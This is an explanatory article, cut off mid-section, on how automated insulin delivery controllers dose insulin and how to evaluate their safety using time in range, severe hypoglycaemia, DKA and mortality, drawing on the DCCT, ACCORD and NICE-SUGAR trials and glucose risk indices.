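# Evaluating automated insulin delivery: time in range, severe hypoglycaemia and survival as joint safety measures

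## How automated insulin delivery works and how it can do harm

Automated insulin delivery (AID) is a treatment for diabetes in which a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller work together as a closed loop. The sensor estimates glucose every few minutes, and the controller, usually software, uses the estimate to set the next dose. Engineers developed AID mainly for people with type 1 diabetes, an autoimmune disease that leaves the body unable to make insulin, so they must take insulin for life. Insulin lowers blood glucose by reducing the amount the liver releases and by moving glucose from the blood into muscle and fat (McGill, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026, *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes*).

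A healthy pancreas releases a little insulin all the time and more at meals, and insulin treatment copies both patterns. Background (basal) insulin covers the glucose the liver releases between meals and overnight, and generally accounts for up to half of the day's total insulin. Mealtime (bolus) insulin covers the carbohydrate in food. To calculate a bolus, a person divides the grams of carbohydrate by their carbohydrate ratio, the number of grams that one unit of rapid-acting insulin offsets.

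*Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (2026), from the European and American diabetes associations (EASD and ADA), dates home glucose meters to the 1970s, pumps to the 1990s, continuous glucose monitors (CGMs) to the 2000s and AID to 2016. In September 2016, US regulators approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. An earlier, simpler device, the low-glucose suspend pump, stops insulin delivery when the sensor reading falls below a threshold. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) reports that such pumps reduce low glucose but sometimes increase high glucose. A full closed-loop controller can raise the dose as well as lower it.

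### One dosing decision

The 670G adjusts background insulin every five minutes, according to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (2025). What goes into a single decision is easiest to follow with numbers. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, tested controllers on simulated patients, among them an adult for whom one unit of insulin offsets 9.92 g of carbohydrate or lowers glucose by 35.7 mg/dL. Suppose this adult's sensor shows 200 mg/dL, the target is 120, and a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate is on the table. The standard rule is:

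bolus = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

The meal needs 60 ÷ 9.92 = 6.0 units and correcting the high reading takes another 80 ÷ 35.7 = 2.2 units, so the bolus is about 8.3 units on top of the background rate. This dose is hard to get right because the controller has only rough values for most of the inputs.

Sensor readings lag behind blood glucose because sensors measure glucose in the fluid under the skin. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (Colobatiu, Mihaiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at 5 to 15 minutes. The discrepancy grows when glucose changes quickly, as it does after meals and during exercise. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a ten-minute delay means the sensor shows 80 mg/dL when blood glucose is 60. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* (2024) describes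 this situation, in which blood glucose is already low but the sensor has not sounded an alarm.

Readings can also be wrong in other ways. A difference of around 10% from a reference measurement counts as good enough for routine use. The drug hydroxyurea makes some sensors read falsely high, which can lead to an insulin overdose. Pressure on the sensor site, as when someone sleeps on it, can produce a false low, and a controller may respond by withholding insulin the person needs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) therefore includes these "compression lows" in its tests.

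Then the dose itself is slow. McGill and colleagues give rapid-acting insulin up to 30 minutes to show a measurable effect, up to an hour to reach its highest concentration, and up to five hours in the body. The peak in glucose-lowering effect comes later than the peak in concentration: *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes* (2017), a study of adults using a closed loop for 12 weeks, estimated it at 79 minutes. So at almost any moment of the day some insulin from earlier doses is still waiting to act. The usual name for this quantity is *insulin on board*. Emerson and colleagues estimate it by giving each past dose a weight that starts at one and shrinks in a straight line to zero over four hours:

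insulin on board = sum over k = 0 to N of (1 − k ÷ (N + 1)) × (dose given k steps ago)

The four hours consist of N + 1 steps. In this calculation, the insulin remaining from a dose falls in a straight line, with three quarters left after one hour and half after two. Real insulin acts slowly at first, peaks and then tails off, so the straight line is a simplification, as Emerson and colleagues acknowledge.

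Suppose that two hours after taking 8.3 units, the adult in the earlier example has absorbed all 60 g of carbohydrate, but half the bolus, 4.1 units, has yet to act. By the same arithmetic, glucose is now near 268 mg/dL. No more insulin is needed, because the remaining 4.1 units will lower glucose by 148 mg/dL, to the target of 120. A controller that ignored insulin on board would deliver another 4.1 units, which would bring the calculated glucose below zero. Well before that, the person would need sugar or someone else's help. Clinicians call this error dose stacking. Fox and colleagues guard against it crudely in their version of the rule, which corrects a high reading only at a meal and only if the person has not eaten in the previous three hours.

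The user supplies the carbohydrate figure through *meal announcement*, which means telling the controller when they eat and how much carbohydrate the food contains, ideally early enough for insulin delivery to start 15 to 20 minutes before the meal. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026), a systematic review of algorithms that work without announcements, notes that people often misjudge the amount or forget to enter it. The first sign of an unannounced meal is rising glucose. The sensor reading lags by ten minutes and insulin takes 79 minutes to reach its peak effect, so the strongest response comes about an hour and a half after the rise began. In people without diabetes, glucose often peaks about 30 minutes after a meal. A late response typically leads to high glucose soon after eating and low glucose some hours later, because the insulin is still acting after the food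 has been absorbed.

The pump can stop delivering insulin, but it cannot remove what is already under the skin. Some experimental systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Boughton and Hovorka found none on the market in 2021, and McGill and colleagues still listed technical and safety limitations five years later. For nearly everyone, the remedy for low glucose is to eat carbohydrate. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) advises 15 g for most people, but usually only 5 to 10 g for AID users. This works if the person is awake, notices the low and can swallow.

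### How controllers choose the dose

In an evaluation, the term "controller" has to cover anything that picks the dose, whether it is a person with a formula, a conventional algorithm, a trained neural network or a language model.

The simplest case is rule-based basal-bolus dosing, which combines a fixed background rate with the mealtime rule above. Fox and colleagues use it to represent an idealised patient who counts every gram of carbohydrate correctly, which makes human dosing look better than it would in daily life.

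Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, common in industry, sets the dose from three terms:

dose = a × (glucose − target) + b × (running total of past differences) + c × (latest change in glucose)

The constants a, b and c need tuning for each person. The first term responds to the current glucose level, the second to how long glucose has been off target, and the third to where it is heading. All three respond only after glucose has changed, so PID reacts late to meals and, according to Emerson and colleagues, tends to overestimate how much insulin is needed after them. The 670G uses a PID algorithm with an added insulin-feedback term, which reduces the dose when earlier insulin is still active.

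Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the person's glucose to predict how different insulin doses would affect it over the next few hours, then picks the dose predicted to keep glucose closest to the target. It repeats the calculation at each step with a new reading. CamAPS FX, a phone app with an algorithm from the University of Cambridge, is a commercial example. The predictions can only be as accurate as the model, and Emerson and colleagues object that these models are usually linear or otherwise simplified.

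In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns its own dosing rule. It tries doses, receives a numerical reward based on the glucose levels that follow, and gradually shifts towards doses that lead to higher rewards. The controller that Fox and colleagues trained uses a neural network to calculate the next dose from the last four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, recorded at five-minute steps. Without meal announcements, its insulin delivery peaked about 30 minutes after a simulated meal, compared with about 60 minutes for PID. Trial and error on a real patient would involve dangerous doses, so researchers train such controllers on simulated patients. Emerson and colleagues studied an alternative, offline RL, in which the program learns from a fixed record of another controller's decisions without trying any doses during training.

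Systems of each type also differ in who handles meals. In a *hybrid* closed loop, the software manages background insulin and the user announces meals; in a *fully* closed loop, the user enters nothing. Most commercial systems are hybrid. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* (2023) describes the slow action of insulin under the skin as the main obstacle to full automation, and McGill and colleagues conclude that fully automated approaches have not consistently matched a carbohydrate-counted bolus. However, *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) reports on a residential camp where 16 adolescents spent three days on each of exact carbohydrate entry, rough meal announcement and no announcement. Their average time at 70 to 180 mg/dL was between 79.9% and 83.3%, with no notable difference between the three methods. A study of 16 supervised adolescents over nine days is too small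 to rule out a difference that would matter, and is unlikely to include a rare emergency.

### Too much insulin and too little

Rapid-acting insulin takes effect quickly enough that an overdose can kill someone during one night's sleep. The brain depends on glucose, and symptoms of a shortage, such as confusion, begin when blood glucose falls to about 54 mg/dL. If untreated, low blood glucose can progress to loss of consciousness, seizure, coma or death. It can also kill indirectly by causing a fall or a car crash.

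Too little insulin usually does harm over years. Cells in the nerves, retina and kidneys take up glucose without insulin, so when the level in the blood is high, the level inside them is high too. According to the American Diabetes Association, long exposure to high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. A single afternoon at 250 mg/dL adds very little to this damage, whereas an afternoon at 30 mg/dL could be fatal. The user and their doctor therefore have time to notice and change the settings if a controller keeps glucose too high, but they may not if it lets glucose fall too low.

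The one large exception is diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), an emergency that develops over hours to days when insulin runs out. Besides lowering glucose, insulin limits the release of fatty acids from body fat. Without it, large amounts of fatty acids enter the blood, and the liver turns them into ketones, which are acidic. Doctors diagnose DKA when three things are present together: glucose of at least 200 mg/dL or known diabetes; raised ketones (3.0 mmol/L or more of the main ketone in blood, or a clearly positive urine test); and acidic blood, with a pH below 7.3 or bicarbonate below 18 mmol/L.

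An interruption in insulin delivery can cause DKA in pump users because a pump delivers only rapid-acting insulin. People who inject long-acting background insulin have a reserve under the skin, but if a pump's tube blocks or its controller holds delivery at zero, most of the user's insulin is gone within about five hours. Withholding insulin prevents lows for a while but then becomes dangerous, which is why the American Diabetes Association tells people on intensive insulin treatment never to stop their basal insulin, even when they are not eating.

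DKA is also not very rare, and it doesn't always show on a glucose trace. The association cites recent rates of up to 44.5 to 82.6 high-glucose crises, mostly DKA in type 1 diabetes, per 1,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one person followed for one year). About 0.2% of people with type 1 diabetes admitted to hospital for DKA die there, though mortality is much higher in poorer countries. Around one in ten people with DKA arrive with glucose below 200 mg/dL, so an evaluator who has only glucose readings can miss those cases.

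### Glucose bands and severe hypoglycaemia

Clinicians sort sensor readings into five bands. American papers mostly give glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and many others use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Dividing a value in mg/dL by 18 converts it to mmol/L.

| Band | mg/dL | mmol/L | Clinical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | above 250 | above 13.9 | Level 2 hyperglycaemia |
| High | 181–250 | 10.1–13.9 | Level 1 hyperglycaemia |
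| In range | 70–180 | 3.9–10.0 | Target range |
| Low | 54–69 | 3.0–3.8 | Level 1 hypoglycaemia |
| Very low | below 54 | below 3.0 | Level 2 hypoglycaemia |

*Time in range* (TIR) is the share of time spent in the middle band. *Time below range* (TBR) is the share spent below 70 mg/dL, which includes both low bands. Each band has a recommended limit.

Level 3 hypoglycaemia on the clinical scale, also called *severe hypoglycaemia*, is an event in which a person's mental or physical state is so altered that they need someone else's help to recover, whatever their glucose reading. A man found confused at 60 mg/dL who needs his wife to give him glucagon has had a severe event, but a woman who wakes at 48 mg/dL and recovers by eating glucose tablets has not, even though her reading was very low and his was not.

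Low sensor readings are also far more common than severe hypoglycaemia. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, any of which may fall below 54 mg/dL. McGill and colleagues cite figures of 36 to 41 severe events per 100 patient-years in type 1 diabetes, or about one every two and a half years for the average person.

Technical papers often conflate very low glucose readings with severe hypoglycaemia, which clinically means needing another person's help to recover. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) classes any glucose below 40 mg/dL as "severe" hypoglycaemia, and some simulation studies use a threshold of 54 mg/dL. Counting very low readings is worthwhile because they are a strong risk factor for later severe events. But whether a person at 45 mg/dL can manage alone also depends on factors such as whether they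 are asleep, whether they can still feel when their glucose is low and whether they have sugar within reach. "No severe hypoglycaemia" in a paper may mean that no reading fell below a chosen threshold or that nobody needed help, so readers have to find the definition before they can interpret the result.

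## What time in range, severe lows and death each tell you

Anyone evaluating an insulin controller must first decide which outcomes to count. Before glucose sensors were common, doctors judged insulin treatment mainly by HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached to it. Red blood cells live for about four months, so HbA1c reflects average glucose over roughly the past two or three months. A value of 7% corresponds to an average of about 154 mg/dL. Three large trials tested the effects of lowering average glucose, and their combined results gave evaluators reason to count complications, severe lows and deaths separately.

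### The DCCT: fewer complications, more severe lows

For decades after the discovery of insulin in 1921, doctors argued over whether high glucose itself causes the eye, kidney and nerve damage that people with diabetes develop. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) tested this, according to *DCCT Study*, a history from EDIC, the project that later followed the participants. Between 1983 and 1989, 29 clinics in the United States and Canada enrolled 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 13 to 39, and randomly assigned them to conventional or intensive treatment. The conventional group took one or two insulin injections a day and aimed to stay well and free of symptoms. The intensive group used a pump or at least three injections a day, tested their blood often and aimed for near-normal glucose. HbA1c started at about 9% in both groups, then fell to about 7% in the intensive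 group and stayed near 9% in the conventional group.

The trial followed people for 6.5 years on average. Its main report, *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes* (1993), found that intensive treatment cut the risk of developing eye disease by 76% among people who had none at the start, and slowed its progression by 54% among those with mild disease. Nerve disease fell by 60% and albuminuria, a sign of kidney damage, by 54%.

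The DCCT Research Group (1995) reported the harms in a separate paper, *Adverse Events and Their Association With Treatment Regimens*, which used the clinical definition of severe hypoglycaemia.

| Events per 100 patient-years | Intensive | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 61.2 | 18.7 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia with coma or seizure | 16.3 | 5.4 |
| DKA | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Death from any cause | 0.15 | 0.08 |

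Seven people died in the intensive group and four in the conventional group. The ratio of the death rates was 1.74, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 5.95, so the data fit anything from half to six times the risk. A committee that did not know each person's treatment judged hypoglycaemia a possible cause of two deaths, one in each group. One man had been driving a car and the other a tractor. Diabetes was the principal cause of only one death, from DKA, in a man on intensive treatment who fell into a coma at home. Counting only deaths would not have shown that severe hypoglycaemia was about three times as common in the intensive group. Multiplying the rates of severe hypoglycaemia by the years of follow-up gives about 2,900 severe lows in that group and 900 in the conventional group.

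Over a longer period, however, intensive treatment was associated with fewer deaths. *Association Between 7 Years of Intensive Treatment of Type 1 Diabetes* followed the same people until the end of 2012. Over an average of 27 years, 43 people in the original intensive group and 64 in the conventional group died, HMP Global Learning Network reported. That is about a third fewer, although the confidence interval only just excluded no difference. Cardiovascular disease caused 24 of the 107 deaths and cancer 21. The survival benefit of lower glucose took decades to appear, so an evaluation that lasts weeks or months can detect only the deaths that a controller causes quickly.

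The DCCT is the best evidence that lower average glucose protects people with type 1 diabetes, but it is weaker evidence that lower glucose must bring more severe lows. Its participants chose their doses by hand from a few finger-prick tests a day, and no device reduced their insulin while they slept. According to EDIC, the risk of severe lows depended only weakly on glucose level and more strongly on which treatment people were using. After the trial ended, the rates in the two groups converged, to 36.6 per 100 patient-years in the former intensive group and 40.8 in the former conventional group, according to HealthDay. *Hemoglobin A1c Levels and Risk of Severe Hypoglycemia*, a study of 37,539 young people in Germany and Austria, recorded a fall from 42.3 severe lows per 100 patient-years in 1995 to 17.6 in 2012, and from 13.5 comas to 1.8. Better insulin delivery can therefore change the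 trade-off between lower glucose and severe lows, but this has to be shown for each new controller.

The DCCT also turned away many of the people most at risk. In the main recruitment period, it excluded anyone with more than two hypoglycaemic seizures or comas in the previous two years. The DCCT Research Group warned that its rates might not apply to unselected patients. The same problem affects any AID trial that recruits only people who already manage their diabetes well.

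### ACCORD and NICE-SUGAR: did the lows cause the deaths?

The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) enrolled more than 10,000 people with type 2 diabetes, in their early sixties on average, who had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% and the standard group for 7.0% to 7.9%. The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because 257 people in that group had died, against 203 in the standard group, a 22% higher death rate (confidence interval 1% to 46%). The main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, showed no clear difference. About 10% of the intensive group had a low that needed medical help, compared with 3.5% of the standard group.

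Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, found little evidence in the ACCORD records that severe lows caused the 54 extra deaths in the intensive group. People who had had a severe low were more likely to die in both groups. However, lows that needed medical help could account for only an estimated 3.4% of deaths in the intensive group and 5.4% in the standard group, or about 9 and 11 people. Even the top of the confidence interval for the intensive group, 12.3%, comes to about 32 deaths, well below 54. Some recent papers still suggest that lows caused the extra deaths, including *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, the protocol for a trial in type 2 diabetes.

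Other findings fit poorly with the idea that very low glucose was killing people. NEJM Journal Watch summarised an analysis in which the excess risk was confined to intensively treated people who had missed the target, with an average HbA1c that stayed above 7%. *The effects of baseline characteristics, glycaemia treatment approach, and glycated haemoglobin concentration* (Miller, Bonds and colleagues, 2010) found that people with poorer glucose control had more severe lows in both groups. *Hypoglycaemia, Abnormal Lipids, and Cardiovascular Disease among Chinese with Type 2 Diabetes* recounts that in ADVANCE, another large trial in type 2 diabetes, intensive treatment also raised the share of people with severe lows, from 1.5% to 2.7%, but deaths were similar in the two groups.

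A severe low can also be a sign that someone is already ill. People with failing kidneys clear insulin slowly and frail people may eat little, which makes both groups prone to lows, and both are also more likely to die of something else. *DEVOTE 3*, an analysis of a trial that compared two long-acting insulins in type 2 diabetes, found about two and a half times the risk of death among people who had had a severe low. The risk was still raised a year later, which is hard to explain as a direct effect of the low. Lows may still have caused some deaths in ACCORD without being detected, since someone who dies alone in bed leaves no record of an episode and glucose measurements taken after death are unreliable.

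NICE-SUGAR, published in 2009, tested tight glucose control in intensive care. Doctors gave intravenous insulin to 6,104 critically ill adults, most of them without diabetes, who were randomly assigned a glucose target of either 81 to 108 mg/dL or 180 mg/dL or below. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group, a difference of 78 people. The trial counted any reading of 40 mg/dL or lower as severe hypoglycaemia, because the usual definition, needing another person's help, means little for sedated patients. Such readings occurred in 6.8% of the tightly controlled group and 0.5% of the other.

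In 2012, the NICE-SUGAR investigators examined whether lows had caused the excess deaths under tight control. Mortality was 23.5% among patients who had never had a low, 28.5% among those whose lowest reading was between 41 and 70 mg/dL, and 35.4% among those who had reached 40 or below. The tightly controlled group contained about 1,760 more people with a moderate low and 190 more with a severe one. If lows caused all of the difference in mortality between patients with and without them, these additional cases would account for roughly 110 deaths, more than the 78 excess deaths observed. Lows were therefore common enough to explain the excess in NICE-SUGAR, unlike recorded lows in ACCORD. But patients with liver failure or sepsis are especially likely both to have lows and to die, and the investigators did not conclude that lows caused the deaths.

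Neither trial provides much direct evidence about AID in type 1 diabetes. The ACCORD participants were older, had type 2 diabetes and often took several glucose-lowering drugs, while those in NICE-SUGAR were in intensive care. The trials are useful to an evaluator mainly because they show why a study should count deaths as well as measure glucose. In both, the treatment improved glucose figures as intended, and the investigators discovered the extra deaths only because they were counting them.

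### From an average to a range

HbA1c cannot show lows because it reflects average glucose. Suppose one person's glucose stays close to 154 mg/dL all day, while another's is 50 mg/dL for two hours every night and about 163 for the other 22 hours. Both average 154 and would have an HbA1c of about 7%, but the second person is in danger every night. HbA1c also changes slowly, and anaemia and other conditions that alter the lifespan of red blood cells can distort it.

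Continuous sensors made it possible to measure the time spent in each glucose range, which average glucose does not show. In sensor data from 497 adults with type 1 diabetes, 68% had an average glucose equivalent to an HbA1c below 7%, but only 39% met all seven recommended glucose targets, which include limits on lows and variability.

The first long-term evidence for TIR came from the DCCT's old records, because few people had worn sensors for long enough to develop complications. The participants had pricked a finger seven times in one day every three months. *Validation of Time in Range as an Outcome Measure for Diabetes Clinical Trials* (Beck and colleagues, 2019) used those readings to estimate each person's TIR. For every 10 percentage points less time in range, the risk of eye disease progressing rose by 64% and the risk of early kidney damage by 40%. Seven readings a day, none taken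 during sleep, give only a rough estimate of TIR and almost no information about night-time lows.

TIR also closely tracks average glucose. A TIR of 70% usually goes with an HbA1c of about 7%, so the DCCT data cannot show whether TIR carries information about complications that HbA1c lacks. In an observational study that followed 6,225 adults with type 2 diabetes for about seven years, Lu and colleagues (2021) found that those who had spent half their time or less in range were 83% more likely to die than those above 85%. People with low TIR may have been sicker in other ways, so the study does not show that a controller that raises TIR will extend anyone's life.

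In February 2019 the Advanced Technologies & Treatments for Diabetes congress brought together an international panel of doctors, researchers and people with diabetes to agree on targets. These are the ones for most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes:

| Glucose | Target share of time | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| 70–180 mg/dL | above 70% | more than 16 h 48 min |
| below 70 mg/dL | under 4% | less than 58 min |
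| below 54 mg/dL | under 1% | less than 14 min |
| above 180 mg/dL | under 25% | less than 6 h |
| above 250 mg/dL | under 5% | less than 72 min |

For older people and others at high risk from lows, the panel relaxed the TIR target to 50% and tightened the limit on time below 70 mg/dL to 1%. The targets need to be met together, because a controller can keep someone in range 70% of the time and still leave them low for too much of the rest. The limits on lows came from expert judgement. No trial had shown that danger begins at 4% or at 1%, so we do not know whether a controller with 0.9% of time below 54 mg/dL is safe, or whether 1.1% is much worse.

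A later consensus statement on research, *Continuous glucose monitoring and metrics for clinical trials* (Battelino and colleagues, 2023), recommended that trials report time in, below and above range alongside HbA1c, using at least 14 days of sensor data. It regarded a difference of 3 percentage points in average TIR between two groups, or 43 minutes a day, as clinically meaningful. That threshold is reasonable for benefit but would be far too coarse for harm, because an extra 43 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL would be three times the recommended daily limit.

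### The 2026 roadmap and the tight range

On 9 October 2026, Marks, Hilliard, Kovatchev and colleagues published *Roadmap to fully closing the loop to optimize health in type 1 diabetes* in *Diabetes Technology & Therapeutics*. It updates a plan that the research charity Breakthrough T1D, then called JDRF, first issued in 2009. It also defines what a fully closed-loop system must achieve, whatever technology it uses. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes the classes, which use time in tight range (TITR), the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 140 mg/dL.

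| Class | Time at 70–140 mg/dL | Time below 54 mg/dL | Exercise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | above 50% | under 1% | no |
| 2 | above 70% | under 1% | no |
| 1 | above 90% | under 1% | no |
| 1a | above 90% | under 1% | yes |

A system in any class must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, although HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) notes that some people may still want to give themselves a mealtime dose. The exercise test requires 30 minutes of moderate activity with no time below 54 mg/dL. Marks explains in HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) that fear of lows keeps many people from exercising, but that the test is ambitious enough to reserve for the top class. The test is still easier than daily life because the person starts in the tight range and has eaten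 no carbohydrate for two hours, so little mealtime insulin is left to act. A walk straight after lunch would be harder for a controller to handle.

The roadmap also requires trials to recruit a representative group and measure diabetes distress (the emotional strain of living with the condition) and quality of life. People who start with poor scores must improve, and those who start with good scores must not get worse. Isaacs says this requirement is meant to prevent trials from enrolling only highly engaged people on low-carbohydrate diets, whose results would make almost any controller look good.

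According to Isaacs, the roadmap uses the tight range partly because emerging evidence ties it more closely than TIR to small blood vessel damage and glucose variability. The tight range also makes it easier to distinguish between good systems. The diabetologist Thomas Danne proposed an earlier version of the classes at a 2025 conference, where he pointed out that people without diabetes spend 96% of their time between 70 and 140 mg/dL. Close Concerns' *ATTD-Asia 2025 Day #3 Highlights* (2025) reports his example of a system that delivers both insulin and glucagon, which raised TIR from 56% to 80%. That looks excellent, but the system's TITR was only about 57%, which falls in class 3 on the 2026 thresholds.

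A controller can increase time in tight range simply by giving more insulin. If more than half of a system's readings are between 70 and 140 mg/dL, its median must be below 140, so the designer has to lower typical glucose. Whether that is safe depends on how much glucose varies. The table below shows three cases, assuming that glucose follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. "Spread" is the standard deviation as a share of the average.

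| | Average 150, spread 33% | Average 130, spread 33% | Average 130, spread 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 75% | 84% | 92% |
| Time at 70–140 mg/dL | 46% | 61% | 66% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.13% | 0.51% | 0.03% |

The second column differs from the first only because average glucose is lower. Time in tight range rises by 15 percentage points, enough to cross the threshold for class 3, but time below 54 mg/dL quadruples. The second controller still meets the 1% limit on time below 54, and it just meets the 2019 panel's 4% limit on time below 70. The third controller has a similar tight-range score but far fewer lows, because it also keeps glucose steadier. Ranking by tight range alone would place the second and third controllers close together despite this difference in lows.

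The 1% limit therefore protects users from the worst controllers but gives designers no reason to go lower once a system is under it. Isaacs's criteria for the classes do not include severe hypoglycaemia, DKA or death. An evaluator can still use the tight range as a measure of benefit, but should check how very low glucose changed as well as whether the controller passes the limit. They should also be suspicious of a gain in time in tight range that comes with lower average glucose and no reduction in spread.

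### What each outcome misses

TIR does not measure how deep a low is. Readings of 69 and 35 mg/dL both count as out of range. The limit on time below 54 mg/dL helps, but it treats 53 and 30 the same. Averaging over many days also hides short, dangerous episodes. A single three-hour stretch at 35 mg/dL could kill someone, but it makes up only 0.9% of a fortnight, so the record would still meet every target on lows if there were no others. Similarly, five hours without insulin from a blocked pump can be the start of DKA but make up only 1.5% of a fortnight.

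Counts of severe hypoglycaemia measure a danger that the percentages miss, but the events are too rare for most trials to measure well. A three-month trial of 100 people yields 25 patient-years. At the 2012 rates from Germany and Austria, it would record about four severe lows and most likely no comas. Investigators therefore often pool severe events with milder ones. *Addressing the Lingering Challenge of Hypoglycemia in T1D* (Buse, 2026) discusses a drug now in a trial whose main outcome combines level 2 events (glucose below 54 mg/dL) and level 3 events (needing help). Pooling produces enough events to analyse, but nearly all of them will be level 2, so the total could fall even if level 3 events, which matter most, became more common.

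The count of severe lows also depends on who is nearby and what people remember. The DCCT relied on participants to report episodes promptly and asked them again every three months. A person who lives alone, passes out at night and wakes up hours later may never know they had a severe low.

Changing a definition cannot hide a death, but death is the least informative outcome in a short study. The DCCT recorded 11 deaths in about 9,500 patient-years. At that rate, the expected number of deaths in the same three-month trial of 100 people would be 0.03. The trial would probably record none whether the controller was safe or made death ten times as likely. Most deaths that do occur have little to do with the controller. The 11 in the DCCT included a suicide, a lung cancer and a passenger killed in a car crash. An evaluator who counts deaths in people therefore needs independent reviewers to judge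 the cause of each one without knowing which controller the person was using. The reviewers have to look for too little insulin as well as too much, since the only DCCT death attributed mainly to diabetes was from DKA.

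## Calculating the glucose measures and composite scores

All the common glucose measures are calculated from the same sensor readings, and a typical sensor produces 2,880 of these in ten days. The measures differ in how heavily they count a reading of 200, 60 or 20 mg/dL. Three invented ten-day traces illustrate the differences, and the table shows how many readings each trace has at each glucose level.

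| Trace | 120 mg/dL | 200 mg/dL | 45 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,160 | 720 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2,160 | 576 | 144 | 0 |
| C | 2,160 | 576 | 0 | 144 |

Real glucose does not jump between fixed values, but this simplification is harmless because none of these measures depends on the order of the readings. In both B and C, 5% of readings are low, which equals 72 minutes a day. Some people can still treat themselves at 45 mg/dL, but at 20 mg/dL a person would very probably be unconscious and could die. A good safety measure should therefore give C a far worse score than B.

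### Percentages and variability

Time in range (TIR) is a count divided by a count:

TIR = 100 × (readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL) ÷ (all readings)

Time in range is 100 × 2,160 ÷ 2,880, or 75%, for each trace. Time below range (TBR) uses the readings below 70 in the same way, and time below 54 uses those below 54. Both are 0% for A and 5% for B and C, so the three percentages do not distinguish B from C.

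The denominator contains only the readings the sensor recorded, so gaps in the data are left out of the calculation. If sensors tend to fail or lose contact during lows, the percentages will look better than they should. Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, used only traces with at least 92% of the possible readings.

The glucose limits also need checking. In *DiabAgent*, a test of language-model controllers on simulated patients, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) define "time in range" as 4 to 8 mmol/L, about 72 to 144 mg/dL, but keep 70 mg/dL as the limit for a low. A value of 71 mg/dL is therefore neither in range nor low, and the resulting TIR is closer to what other papers call time in tight range. They calculate all their measures from the simulated patient's true glucose, which the controller does not receive. This is the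 right choice for judging harm, because sensor error can mask a real low or produce a false one.

Variability needs one more step. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the coefficient of variation (CV) expresses it as a share of the mean:

CV = 100 × SD ÷ mean glucose

An international consensus recommends CV as the main measure of glucose variability, according to *Log-linear relationship between endogenous insulin secretion and glycemic variability*. Trace A has a mean of 140 and an SD of 34.6, which gives a CV of 24.7%. The CV is 28.4% for B and 31.1% for C. These values put the traces in the right order, but even C's is below the average of 35% for the 225 real patients in the data set that Klonoff and colleagues used.

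CV does badly here because it depends on distance in mg/dL, and glucose can rise much further above the target than it can fall below it. Suppose someone spends 95% of the time at 120 mg/dL. The SD is 39 if the other 5% is at 300 but only 16 if it is at 45, although the low glucose is the more immediate danger. For this reason, Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, advises against using SD to measure glucose variability.

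### The low and high blood glucose indices

In 1997 Boris Kovatchev and colleagues introduced a pair of indices that correct for the lopsided scale. They stretch the low end and compress the high end, so that 20 and 600 mg/dL end up equally far from a neutral point at 112.5. For a glucose reading g in mg/dL, with ln the natural logarithm:

f(g) = 1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381)

risk(g) = 10 × f(g)²

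A reading's risk counts as low-glucose risk if the reading is below 112.5, where f is negative, and as high-glucose risk if it is above 112.5, where f is positive. The *low blood glucose index* (LBGI) is the sum of the low-glucose risks divided by the total number of readings, including those whose low-glucose risk is zero. The *high blood glucose index* (HBGI) is calculated the same way from the high-glucose risks.

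The natural logarithm of a reading of 45 is 3.807. Raising this to the power 1.084 gives 4.259, subtracting 5.381 gives −1.122, and multiplying by 1.509 gives −1.693. Squaring the result and multiplying by ten gives 28.7. The same steps give 100.0 for a reading of 20. Since 5% of the readings in B and C are low, the LBGI is 0.05 × 28.7 = 1.4 for B, 0.05 × 100.0 = 5.0 for C, and zero for A.

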